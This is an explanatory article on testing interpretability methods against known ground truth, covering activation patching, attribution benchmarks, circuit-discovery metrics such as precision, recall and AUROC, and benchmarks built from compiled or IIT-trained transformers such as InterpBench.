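# How to evaluate interpretability methods against ground truth across model architectures

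## What does it mean to test an interpretability method against ground truth?

Training sets a neural network's weights, but nobody writes down what those weights compute. Interpretability methods try to describe this computation. Some mark the parts of an input that drove a prediction, while others identify the internal parts that carry out a task or the concepts that the network represents. Their results can look convincing and still be false. To learn how often a method is wrong, researchers run it on a network for which they already know the right answer and compare the two. That answer, called the ground truth, is the correct account of what the network computes, known from how the network was built or from a check independent of the method under test.

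*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network with three hidden units that takes a number x and returns x. The first unit copies x but has an output weight of 0. The second has an output weight of 2 but always holds 0 because it receives no input. The third copies x and has an output weight of 1. The hidden layer therefore holds (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. Anyone who reads the six weights can see that only the third unit carries x to the output.

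Suppose a researcher cannot read the weights and wants to find where the network stores x. A common test is to run the network on 5, save some of its hidden activity, run it again on 3 with the saved activity written in, and check whether the output changes to 5. Overwriting the third unit does this, but so does overwriting the activity along the diagonal between the first two units, the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). On the input 3, the hidden layer holds (3, 0, 3). The two runs differ by 2 in the first unit and do not differ in the second. The overwrite spreads that difference evenly across both units, which gives (4, 1, 3), and the output is then 2·1 + 3 = 5. A method that relies on this test could therefore report the first two units and leave out the third. Its precision (the share of reported items that are part of the true answer) and its recall (the share of true items that it reports)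 would both be zero, even though it scored perfectly on its own test.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this example. Treating the three units as the parts of the network is a choice of coordinates, and if one rotates the hidden layer, the diagonal takes over the role of the third unit. They also found the effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different parts of the network. They tested the model on indirect object identification (IOI), in which it reads a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John hands something over, and should predict that Mary receives it. Overwriting one direction inside one layer cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. Overwriting the entire layer, including that direction, raised the preference by 8%. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability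 Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes that "illusion" is the right word for such cases.

### Parts, concepts and interventions

A component is a unit of a network that researchers can switch off or replace, such as the third unit above. A circuit is a subset of components, and the connections (edges) between them, that researchers think performs a task. In the toy network, the circuit is the path from the input through the third unit to the output. A feature is a concept or variable that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations (the values its units take on a given input). For example, GPT-2 Small has a direction for whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. An input attribution method scores how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. For a photograph, these scores can be shown as a heat map over the image.

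Neurons and layers may not be the natural parts of a network, even though its architecture is defined in terms of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things and that some representations seem to span several layers. A ground truth therefore needs clearly stated units before anyone can score a method against it.

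Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or its value on another input, to see what changes. Setting the third unit of the toy network to zero makes the output 0 for every input. Activation patching is ablation in which the replacement comes from a run on another, chosen input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Zeroing a component disrupts whatever it does, whether it handles English grammar, landmarks or locations. The prompt "The Louvre is in" differs only in the landmark, so if patching in the component's activation from that prompt shifts the output towards "Paris", this ties the component to the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the original sentence would instead show where the model tracks the language.

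Patching can also miss true components. Suppose a component C turns on if either A or B is on. Corrupting only A or only B leaves C on, so a sweep that corrupts one component at a time finds C but misses A and B, for a recall of one in three. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the reverse procedure, which copies an activation from an uncorrupted run into a corrupted one, finds all three components here but finds only C when C needs both A and B. Trained models contain such redundancy. When researchers ablate one of the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to copy the correct name, a backup head that is normally inactive partly compensates.

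### Truth about the data and truth about the model

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two notions of ground truth, which can differ: the features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction.

The best-known illustration comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around one input. The paper describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, selected so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. An explanation that highlights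 the snow is therefore correct for this classifier, even though snow is not a feature of wolves. A benchmark that scored explanations against the animal's outline would reject that explanation and accept one that highlighted the muzzle, which played no part in the prediction. After seeing the explanations, 25 of 27 graduate students named the snow as a possible cue, up from 12 before.

Researchers who design the data themselves can still be wrong about which features a network uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on synthetic images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the edge objects. Anyone who treated the data design as ground truth would have penalised an accurate attribution method for leaving out the central objects.

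In some disputes about attribution, both sides are right because they are answering different questions. Shapley values divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging what each one adds when it joins the others, which requires a rule for filling in the inputs that have not yet joined. Suppose a model returns x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. The interventional version fills in missing inputs without regard to those already present, and gives all the credit to x₁. The conditional version infers missing inputs from those present, and since x₂ reveals x₁, the two share the credit equally even though the model ignores x₂. Crediting x₂ is an error if the claim is about what the network computes. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice of version depends on the application. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), opinion is still divided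 between those who hold that the conditional version mistakes association for causation and those who object that the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur.

### Where an answer key comes from

The most certain source of ground truth is a network built to work in a known way. After the failure with the edge objects, Zhang and colleagues set the weights by hand instead of training them. Their main network recognises preset colours, counts the pixels of each and names the most common one, so every foreground pixel matters equally. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small standard image classifier. Other researchers compile a program into transformer weights, or train a network under constraints that make it implement a chosen circuit (a semi-synthetic model). A built network may not resemble a trained one, so Zhang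 and colleagues offer theirs as a sanity check that can expose a bad method but can't certify a good one.

For naturally trained models, earlier human analysis can serve as the answer key. A published circuit used this way is called a reference circuit, and the usual example is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Researchers concluded that the model finds the two names, detects which one repeats and predicts the other; attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the remaining one. Reference circuits are attractive because they describe naturally trained models, but there is no proof that they are complete or the only correct answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*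 (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) uses four reference circuits alongside ten semi-synthetic models, and measures how well each reference reproduces the model's answers instead of assuming that it is better than the alternatives.

In planted training, researchers arrange the data so that the model must learn to use something they chose, but leave the weights to the training process. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of cancer X-rays on which one hospital prints a timestamp. Adding such a mark does not force a model to use it, because the model might still diagnose from the tissue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues therefore first weaken the link between the original image and the label, keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. A model that ignores the mark then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r,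 1 − r), which is 50% at r = 0.5. They trained 100 bird classifiers at that setting, each with one planted cue such as a watermark or a blur, and 70% of them scored above 95% on test images. A model that did not use its cue could score that high only by extreme luck.

Even this key can be drawn too narrowly. If one class has a watermark at the top edge and the other has one at the bottom, a model can identify the second class from the absence of a mark at the top, so the key must cover both edges. The key also locates information only in the input. It doesn't identify which internal components handle the watermark, so a planted cue of this kind cannot be used by itself to score a circuit.

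### Independent verification

An answer key can be wrong, so it needs an independent check. A check is independent if it shares neither the assumptions of the method under test nor the evidence used to build the key. The toy network easily meets this standard because its key comes from reading six weights, without using patching.

One proposed ground truth for attributions, built for a model that tells dogs from birds, failed when it was checked. Its designers had paired each animal with its own type of background. The trained model did well on backgrounds alone, so they concluded that a correct attribution should fall entirely on the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it did just as well on the animals alone. The original test had shown that the model could classify images from the background, but not that it ignored the animal.

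Shared assumptions are harder to spot because they make the key and the method agree. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise a benchmark whose key presupposes that LIME gives correct explanations. Their own key defines the importance of a part as the model's output on the full input minus its output with that part removed, and they say that many of the methods such benchmarks test are based on the same formula. Their synthetic inputs have the advantage that a part can be removed without the artefacts that come from painting over part of a photograph. But if either of two parts is enough for the prediction, removing only one doesn't change the output, so the key and a method based on this formula will both give each part zero importance.

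Reference circuits carry a similar risk. Researchers found the IOI circuit largely by patching, and the discovery algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also uses patching. It starts from the output, overwrites connections one at a time, and keeps those whose replacement changes the result. If the algorithm recovers the published circuit, it may have found the mechanism, or it may have missed the same things as the earlier analysis.

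Showing that a proposed circuit behaves like the full model does not prove that the model computes its outputs that way. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on exclusive-or (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduce its behaviour perfectly. Because these circuits all give the same outputs, choosing among them requires other evidence, such as the weights or interventions for which the circuits imply different results.

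### Why architecture matters

A network's architecture, the design of its computation, determines which parts there are to find and how information moves between them. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, using the same weights at every position, so information moves between neighbouring patches and spreads further only through successive layers. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time, carrying information forward in a hidden state that it updates at each step.

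A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Attention heads move information between tokens, MLP layers transform each token's vector separately, and both add their results to the residual stream. Because these results are added together, researchers can examine each component's contribution separately. A state-space model such as Mamba has no attention heads. It compresses the tokens it has processed into a state of fixed size, and the current input determines what the state keeps and discards.

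Designs vary within the transformer family as well. An attention head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, and the match determines how much of each token's value it copies. In multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values. With 32 heads in groups of four, there are eight sets, and patching one set of keys affects four heads. A method that treats each head, including its keys, as a separate unit therefore fits multi-head attention but not grouped-query attention.

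*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reports that researchers have developed and tested today's methods mostly on transformers. Mamba has no attention heads, so a method that searches over them can't be used on it. In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, so patching one layer can change which experts run later. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the rerouting. Researchers have adapted some tools to state-space models such as Mamba, with varying success.

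Zhang and colleagues define a method as faithful for a class of models if its score stays above a chosen threshold on every model in the class. A score below the threshold on one network with a known answer therefore refutes the claim that a method is faithful, but no single success can establish it. A good score on a transformer is also no evidence about Mamba until someone gives a reason to put the two in the same class.

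## How are precision and recall calculated for a recovered circuit?

Suppose a network has 1,000 possible edges, 20 of which form the circuit for some task. A discovery method reports 30 edges, and 15 of them are correct. The method has in effect classified every edge as in or out of the circuit, with 15 true positives, 15 false positives, 5 false negatives (circuit edges it missed) and 965 true negatives.

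Precision is 15/30 = 0.50, and recall is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.60, which is closer to the lower of the two. A method that reported all 1,000 edges would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02, giving an ordinary average of 0.51 but an F1 of only 0.04. Accuracy is of little use here because the method is right about 980 of the 1,000 edges, or 98%, and so is a method that reports no edges.

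Structural Hamming distance counts the edits needed to turn the reported graph into the true one, so a perfect match scores 0. It is a standard measure in causal discovery, the field that infers cause-and-effect graphs from data. *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability-Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) adds up missing edges, extra edges and edges that point the wrong way. A transformer computes its layers in a fixed order, which determines the direction of each edge, so the distance is false positives plus misses, or 15 + 5 = 20.

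Reporting no edges would also give a distance of 20, even though the 30-edge report finds three quarters of the circuit. The same problem arises on real benchmarks. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scored discovery methods on 16 small transformers with known circuits of two to eight edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, had an average distance of 3.1, only slightly below the 3.3 that an empty report would average.

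The distance also doesn't distinguish missed edges from spurious ones. Missed edges made up 72% to 81% of the errors of the three main methods in that comparison. Yin and colleagues consider spurious edges more harmful in practice, but that depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to find every edge that can produce it.

Averaging precision across models also requires a rule for when a method reports no edges, because its precision is then 0/0. Yin and colleagues count this as 0. Their own method, CircuitLasso, reported no edges on some of the models, and its average precision was 0.71, compared with 0.85 for a refined version of EAP. Adding up the counts from all 16 models and dividing once, which weights each reported edge equally rather than each model, gives about 0.76 for CircuitLasso and 0.75 for the refined EAP.

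### From a ranked list to a curve

Many discovery methods give every edge a score and leave the researcher to decide how many to keep. Suppose the method in the example ranks the edges like this:

| Edges kept | True edges among them | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.084 |
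| 200 | 20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.184 |

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall, here called the true positive rate (TPR), against the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of all edges outside the true circuit that the method reports. When the method keeps 30 edges, the FPR is 15/980 ≈ 0.015.

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. Joining the four points with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.98. The example has 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one true and one false edge, and the true edge has the higher score in all but about 475 of them. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

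The ranking is nearly perfect by this measure, but recovering 18 of the 20 true edges means accepting 82 false ones. The FPR is only 8% because it divides those 82 errors by all 980 false edges in the network, while precision is 18% because it is calculated over the 100 edges kept. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing metrics for image analysis, shows the same effect in a simulation with few positives, where the AUROC was 0.95 but the average precision was 0.32. Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve in one number. For a random ranking, it equals the share of true items, which is 0.02 in the running example.

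*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes, as a general rule, the conclusion of many papers that precision-recall curves are better when positives are rare. AUROC has the same probabilistic meaning whatever the imbalance, and a lower score isn't more informative in itself. The choice between AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) matters when they would rank methods differently. According to *Resolving power* (2023), they agree on the ranking if one method's curve lies above the other's throughout, but if the curves cross, AUPRC favours the method that does better at the top of its list. Researchers who study a circuit usually look only at the top of the list, so they have good reason to report precision. But precision-recall curves are imprecise estimates when there are few positives. In a circuit with two true edges, recall can only be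 0, 0.5 or 1, so a single edge can change the result completely.

Some algorithms don't produce a ranking. ACDC, the algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, keeps the edges whose effect reaches a threshold, so each threshold produces a separate circuit. To draw a ROC curve, its developers ran it at many thresholds, kept the circuits that no other circuit beat on both TPR and FPR, and joined them with pessimistic steps instead of sloping lines. On the four points in the table, steps lower the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.96. With only the 30-edge circuit, the AUROC would be 0.87 with straight lines and 0.74 with steps. The AUROC can therefore depend partly on how many thresholds the researchers tried and how they joined the points.

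### When true edges are rare

Let N be the number of candidate edges and p the share of them that are true. The network has pN true edges, and the method finds TPR·pN of them. It has (1 − p)N false edges, and the method reports FPR·(1 − p)N of those. Precision is the number of true edges found divided by all the edges reported, and N cancels:

precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

In the running example, p is 0.02, TPR is 0.75 and FPR is 15/980. The formula gives 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.015) = 0.50, as before.

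Suppose a detector has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05. If 200 of 1,000 edges are true (p = 0.20), it finds 160 of them and adds 40 false ones, for a precision of 0.80. If only 10 are true (p = 0.01), it finds 8 and adds about 50 false ones, so precision drops to about 0.14, even though the detector is just as good at telling true edges from false ones. To keep a precision of 0.80 in the second case, it would need an FPR of about 0.002, which is 25 times lower.

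This matters for comparisons between architectures because the number of candidate edges depends on the design. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 1,324 candidate edges for the language model Pythia-70m and 80,581 for Pythia-410m. Pythia-1b has only 10,009, despite having more parameters than Pythia-410m, because it has fewer layers and attention heads. If a task used 100 edges in each model, the same detector would have a precision of 0.57 on Pythia-70m, 0.02 on Pythia-410m and 0.14 on Pythia-1b. The whole difference comes from the size of the graph, but someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the method fails on Pythia-410m.

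One remedy is to compare TPR and FPR directly, since neither depends on p, as *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) points out. Another is to put each model's measured TPR and FPR into the formula with the same p, which shows what precision would be if true edges were equally common in both. Both remedies are limited because how a researcher sets the cut-off can change the FPR. A rule that keeps the top 30 edges can report at most 30 false ones, so its FPR shrinks as the graph grows, even if the ranking gets no better.

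### What counts as one item

Precision and recall can also be calculated over components instead of edges. Suppose the 20 true edges connect 10 components, and the 30 reported edges touch 12 components, 9 of which belong to the circuit. Precision is then 9/12 = 0.75 and recall is 9/10 = 0.90, compared with 0.50 and 0.75 when counting edges.

Published results mix these units. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 Small must complete a war's end date with a year later than its start. ACDC recovered all five types of component in the published circuit, so its recall over types was 1. It selected 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had identified by hand, so its precision over edges was 1. Calculating its recall over edges would also require the number of edges in the published circuit.

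Comparing a method that selects components with one that selects edges requires a conversion. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), which supplied the 16 transformers above, counts an edge as reported if the method selected the components at both ends. The paper describes this as a simplification, and it can lower precision. If a method picks exactly the right 10 components and every pair of them could be connected, the conversion counts 45 edges as reported. Only 20 of these are true edges, so precision over edges is 0.44 even though the method selected the components perfectly.

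A similar question arises for attention heads, because an edge can enter a head through its query, key or value. Suppose the true edge enters through the key, but a method reports the edge through the query. This counts as one false positive and one false negative if the inputs are scored separately, but as a correct answer if the unit is the whole head. Gupta and colleagues chose whole heads, which is right for their models because training fixed what each head does but not how it uses its three inputs, so they had no finer answer to score against. In grouped-query attention, where heads share keys, the same rule could add several heads to the circuit for a single reported key.

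The largest change comes from keeping all the outgoing edges of a selected component, which researchers often do when they test whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Suppose the 30 reported edges start from 10 components with 25 outgoing edges each. The circuit under test then has 250 edges, and since only 20 edges in the network are true, its precision can't exceed 0.08. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that keeping all the outgoing edges raised a circuit's accuracy on its task by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. If a paper reports precision for the 30 edges and task accuracy for the 250, the two scores are for different circuits.

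To compare the size of circuits that use different units, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a weighted edge count. They treat a component as equivalent to all of its outgoing edges, and part of a component as the matching fraction of those edges:

|C| = the sum, over all edges (u, v) in the circuit C, of |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

Here N_u is the set of neurons in component u, meaning the dimensions of its output vector, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. The fraction is the share of u's neurons that the circuit includes. For example, if a component has 768 neurons and 25 outgoing edges, a single edge from the whole component counts as 1 and the whole component counts as 25. If the circuit includes only 192 of those neurons, with all their connections, they count as 25 × 192/768 = 6.25. Dividing the count by the number of possible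 edges gives the share of the network, so with 1,000 possible edges the whole component makes up 2.5%.

The true circuit in the running example takes up 2% of the network, so a method that can only select whole components would exceed that size by including even one. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is probably why methods that select components did poorly on their benchmark. The count also measures only size, so a quarter of the neurons counts as a quarter of the connection, even if those neurons carry everything the next component uses.

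### What a paper has to report

For its scores to be comparable with others', a paper has to report the number of candidate edges, the number of true edges, and the unit used to count them. The two numbers determine p. If the paper also reports how many correct and false edges were recovered, readers can calculate every measure in this section for a single circuit and recalculate precision for a different p.

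The paper also has to explain how the threshold was set. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 against the ground-truth circuit makes the score too optimistic, because an ordinary network has no known circuit to tune on. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* avoids this by choosing a threshold for each model on a separate control condition, weighing the circuit's size against how closely its output matches the model's. The chosen thresholds kept 32.9% of the edges in the smallest model and 2.6% in the largest, so knowing that a paper used ACDC gives a reader little idea of how many edges it reported.

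A random baseline should have the same number of edges as the reported circuit. Thirty edges drawn at random from the 1,000 would include 0.6 true ones on average, giving a precision of 0.02 and a structural Hamming distance of about 49. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) uses this kind of control because a method can improve its score on some metrics by reporting very few or very many edges. For each simulated dataset, it draws a random graph with as many edges as the method reported and records how often that graph's distance is at least as good as the method's. An empty report is a useful second baseline, since its distance in the running example is 20, the same as the method's.

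The baseline for AUROC is a set of random scores, which has an expected AUROC of 0.5. Mueller and colleagues tested one such set on a model with a known circuit and got 0.44, so a difference of a few hundredths between two methods on a single small circuit may be chance.

The best achievable score may also be below 1. *Sample, estimate, aggregate* (2024) points out that if the data fit several causal graphs equally well and the key contains only one, even an ideal method will on average score below 1. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network, which suggests that circuits can have the same problem. If two circuits of 20 edges are equally correct and share 10 edges, but the key lists only one, a method that returns the other has a precision and recall of 0.50. Where researchers know of such alternatives, they should score each one against the key and publish the result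 next to the random baseline.

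## How can a network be built so that its circuit is known?

Researchers can build a network with a known circuit by describing the computation first, then either compiling that description into weights or training a network to follow it. Compiling makes the circuit certain. Training produces more realistic weights, but researchers then have to check that the network follows the circuit.

### Compiling a program into weights

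The description is usually a program in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021. RASP works on whole sequences, using only operations that a transformer can carry out. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. The "select" step marks which positions each position should read from, and the "aggregate" step averages the values at those positions.

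The program frac_prevs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", it gives:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the third position, for example, the selector marks the first three positions. The values of `is_x` at those positions are 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 1/3.

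Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights. It traces the program into a graph with one node per operation and works out which values each variable can take. It then converts each operation separately. The line for is_x becomes an MLP that outputs 1 for x and 0 for any other token. The selector becomes an attention head's query and key weights, and the aggregate operation becomes its value and output weights. Tracr places these blocks in layers so that each runs after the blocks it depends on, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and fills in the weight matrices.

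The compiled frac_prevs model has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with 12 dimensions for the input and one each for is_x and frac_prevs. The design alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so the model has four layers, of which the first and last do nothing. In the known circuit, the tokens feed the first MLP, the second attention layer reads that MLP's output and the token positions, and its result goes to the output. A discovery method that reports the first attention layer as part of the circuit has made a mistake.

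### Why compiled models are unrepresentative

Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the weights and activations in a compiled model are zero. The model's features also never share dimensions. Trained networks, by contrast, often represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so each dimension carries a mixture of features. A method that inspects one dimension at a time could read off is_x perfectly in the compiled model and still fail on a trained one.

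Lindner and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by compressing compiled models. They froze the weights and trained a single matrix to project the residual stream into fewer dimensions, penalising any difference from the original model in the output or after each layer. The frac_prevs model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting model reached nearly perfect accuracy, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original uses a separate dimension for each position a token might move to, whereas the compressed model seems to store the position as a single number. Despite the penalty, the compiler's labels therefore no longer described the model exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

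### Training a network to follow a circuit

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training (IIT), which makes the intended circuit part of the training objective. The researcher writes a high-level model, such as a short program, and aligns each of its variables with a part of the network. Each training step then works like this:

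1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the high-level model on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source.
3. Run the network on the base, but give the aligned part the activation it has on the source.
4. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the high-level model's output.

Step 3 is activation patching, used here to train a network instead of analysing one. The loss adds up the mismatches over pairs of inputs:

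L_IIT = Σ_(b,s) Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

H is the high-level model, N is the network, V is a variable in H, and Π(V) is the part of the network aligned with it. IntInv(M, b, s, V) is the output of model M on the base b when V takes its value from the source s.

Geiger and colleagues show why correct outputs alone are not enough, using a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, p and q (1 for true, 0 for false):

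h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1, which counts as true if it is above 0

The network answers all four possible inputs correctly. In the intended circuit, h₁ carries p and h₂ carries q. In one test, the base input has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source input has p = 1 and q = 0. Copying h₁ from the source into the base should make the answer true, because h₁ would then carry p = 1 while h₂ still carries q = 1. But the output is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, which is false, because the network relies on the small amount of each input that leaks into the other unit.

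Each of the two units has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 possible swaps, and 6 of them give the wrong output. The network's interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which its output matches the high-level model's, is 26/32 = 81.25%. One IIT update raised this to 100% without changing any of the network's outputs when nothing is swapped.

### Closing the gap that IIT leaves

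IIT never intervenes on parts of the network that have no counterpart in the high-level model, so those parts can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one of its three components. Suppose the aligned component outputs 3x + 2, the others output x and −x, and the network adds up all three. On the input 1, the network correctly outputs 5. Copying the aligned component's activation from a run on 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the high-level model, so there is no error for IIT to correct. But copying the activation of the component that outputs x from the run on 4 gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so a component outside the supposed circuit changes the answer.

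Strict IIT, which Gupta and colleagues developed, adds a penalty for this:

L_strict = Σ_(b,s) Loss( y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U) )

Here y_b is the correct output for the base, and U is a component that is not aligned with any variable. In the example, the loss penalises the network for returning 8 instead of 5. A third loss compares the network's output with the correct answer without any intervention. Gupta and colleagues trained networks with and without the strictness loss. Several components outside the circuit had large effects on the output when the loss was left out, but these effects were close to zero when it was included.

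Strict IIT does not stop an unaligned component from adding a constant to the output. The original version also swaps only one unaligned component at a time, so it can miss backup components like those in GPT-2 Small. For models added later, Gupta and colleagues selected each unaligned component with 50% probability and swapped all the selected ones together.

### InterpBench and its realism

Gupta and colleagues built the benchmark InterpBench this way. It has 86 small transformers, and for 85 of them the circuit comes from a compiled RASP program. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, a 2024 collection of RASP programs and compiled models. The trained networks have up to four attention heads per layer, compared with one or two in most compiled models, so some heads can lie outside the circuit.

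The remaining model implements a simplified, three-step version of the circuit for indirect object identification. Gupta and colleagues aligned each step with an entire layer, so the model can't be used to test whether a method has found the right attention heads.

Most published evaluations use the 16 main models. Gupta and colleagues trained them until each scored 100% on two tests with held-out inputs: interchange intervention accuracy, and a strict version that measures how often the output stays the same when an unaligned component is swapped. Many of the later models fall slightly short, such as one that counts how often each token occurs and scores 99.6% on the strict test.

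Gupta and colleagues checked realism by comparing the weight distributions of different networks for the frac_prevs task. They used KL divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical. The divergence from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the strict IIT model.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether ACDC, a circuit discovery method, behaves similarly on the different kinds of network. They ran it at a range of thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with their average activations, and measured the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the average correlation with ordinary networks was 0.80 for strict IIT models and 0.57 for compiled ones. Plain IIT models reached 0.86, so strictness may reduce realism somewhat, although Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a conclusion.

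These comparisons show that the models resemble ordinary networks of the same size trained on the same small tasks. Language models, by contrast, run many circuits at once and usually have normalisation layers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the InterpBench models made from compiled programs lack these layers. Gupta and colleagues also found that the gradients in their models are very small, possibly because they trained the models to 100% on both tests. This could put discovery methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage they would not have on an ordinary network.

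### Does the answer key hold up?

If the intended circuit is correct, changing a component outside it should not affect the output. Gupta and colleagues tested this on the 16 main models with three kinds of ablation. Resampling, which was also used in training, replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. Under resampling, no component outside a circuit changed more than 9% of outputs, and in 12 of the models the largest effect rounded to zero. Replacing activations with their averages gave the same result, which is better evidence because training had not used it.

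When activations were set to zero instead (zero ablation), at least one component outside the circuit now had an effect of 1% or more in half of the models. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing one such component changed every output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Their own results offer some support for that concern. In a model that detects spam keywords, zeroing the components inside the circuit had no measurable effect, while zeroing one outside it changed 10% of outputs.

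Constant contributions could explain much of the discrepancy. Suppose a component always adds 2 to some value, and later layers depend on that 2. Resampling and averaging both leave the 2 in place, but zeroing removes it. The component belongs to the circuit if the circuit is defined as everything the network needs, but not if it is defined as only what carries information about the input. InterpBench uses the narrower definition, so a method based on zero ablation can lose precision by reporting a component that the network needs.

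Constants cannot easily explain what happened when Gupta and colleagues replaced all the components outside the circuit with their averages at once. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100% and was below 90% on half of them. On frac_prevs, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and 84% stayed within 0.25, which is a generous margin for a fraction between 0 and 1.

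Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating so many components pushes the activations outside their normal range. But if those components were constant, replacing them with their averages would change nothing, so the drop suggests that some of them vary with the input and matter in combination. Training that swaps one component at a time could miss these combined effects. The key is well supported as a list of components that matter individually, but less well supported as a complete account of how the network gets its answer.

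### How many circuits the benchmark really has

The 86 models contain far fewer than 86 distinct circuits. Tan and colleagues examined 84 of the models, all except what they count as two versions of the indirect-object model. They found that 48 duplicated the circuits of 8 others and one released model was defective, which leaves 35 distinct circuits. Many of the programs apply a single function, such as doubling or taking the square root, to each number in a sequence, and one MLP can do this whatever the function is. An average over the whole benchmark therefore counts a few simple circuits many times.

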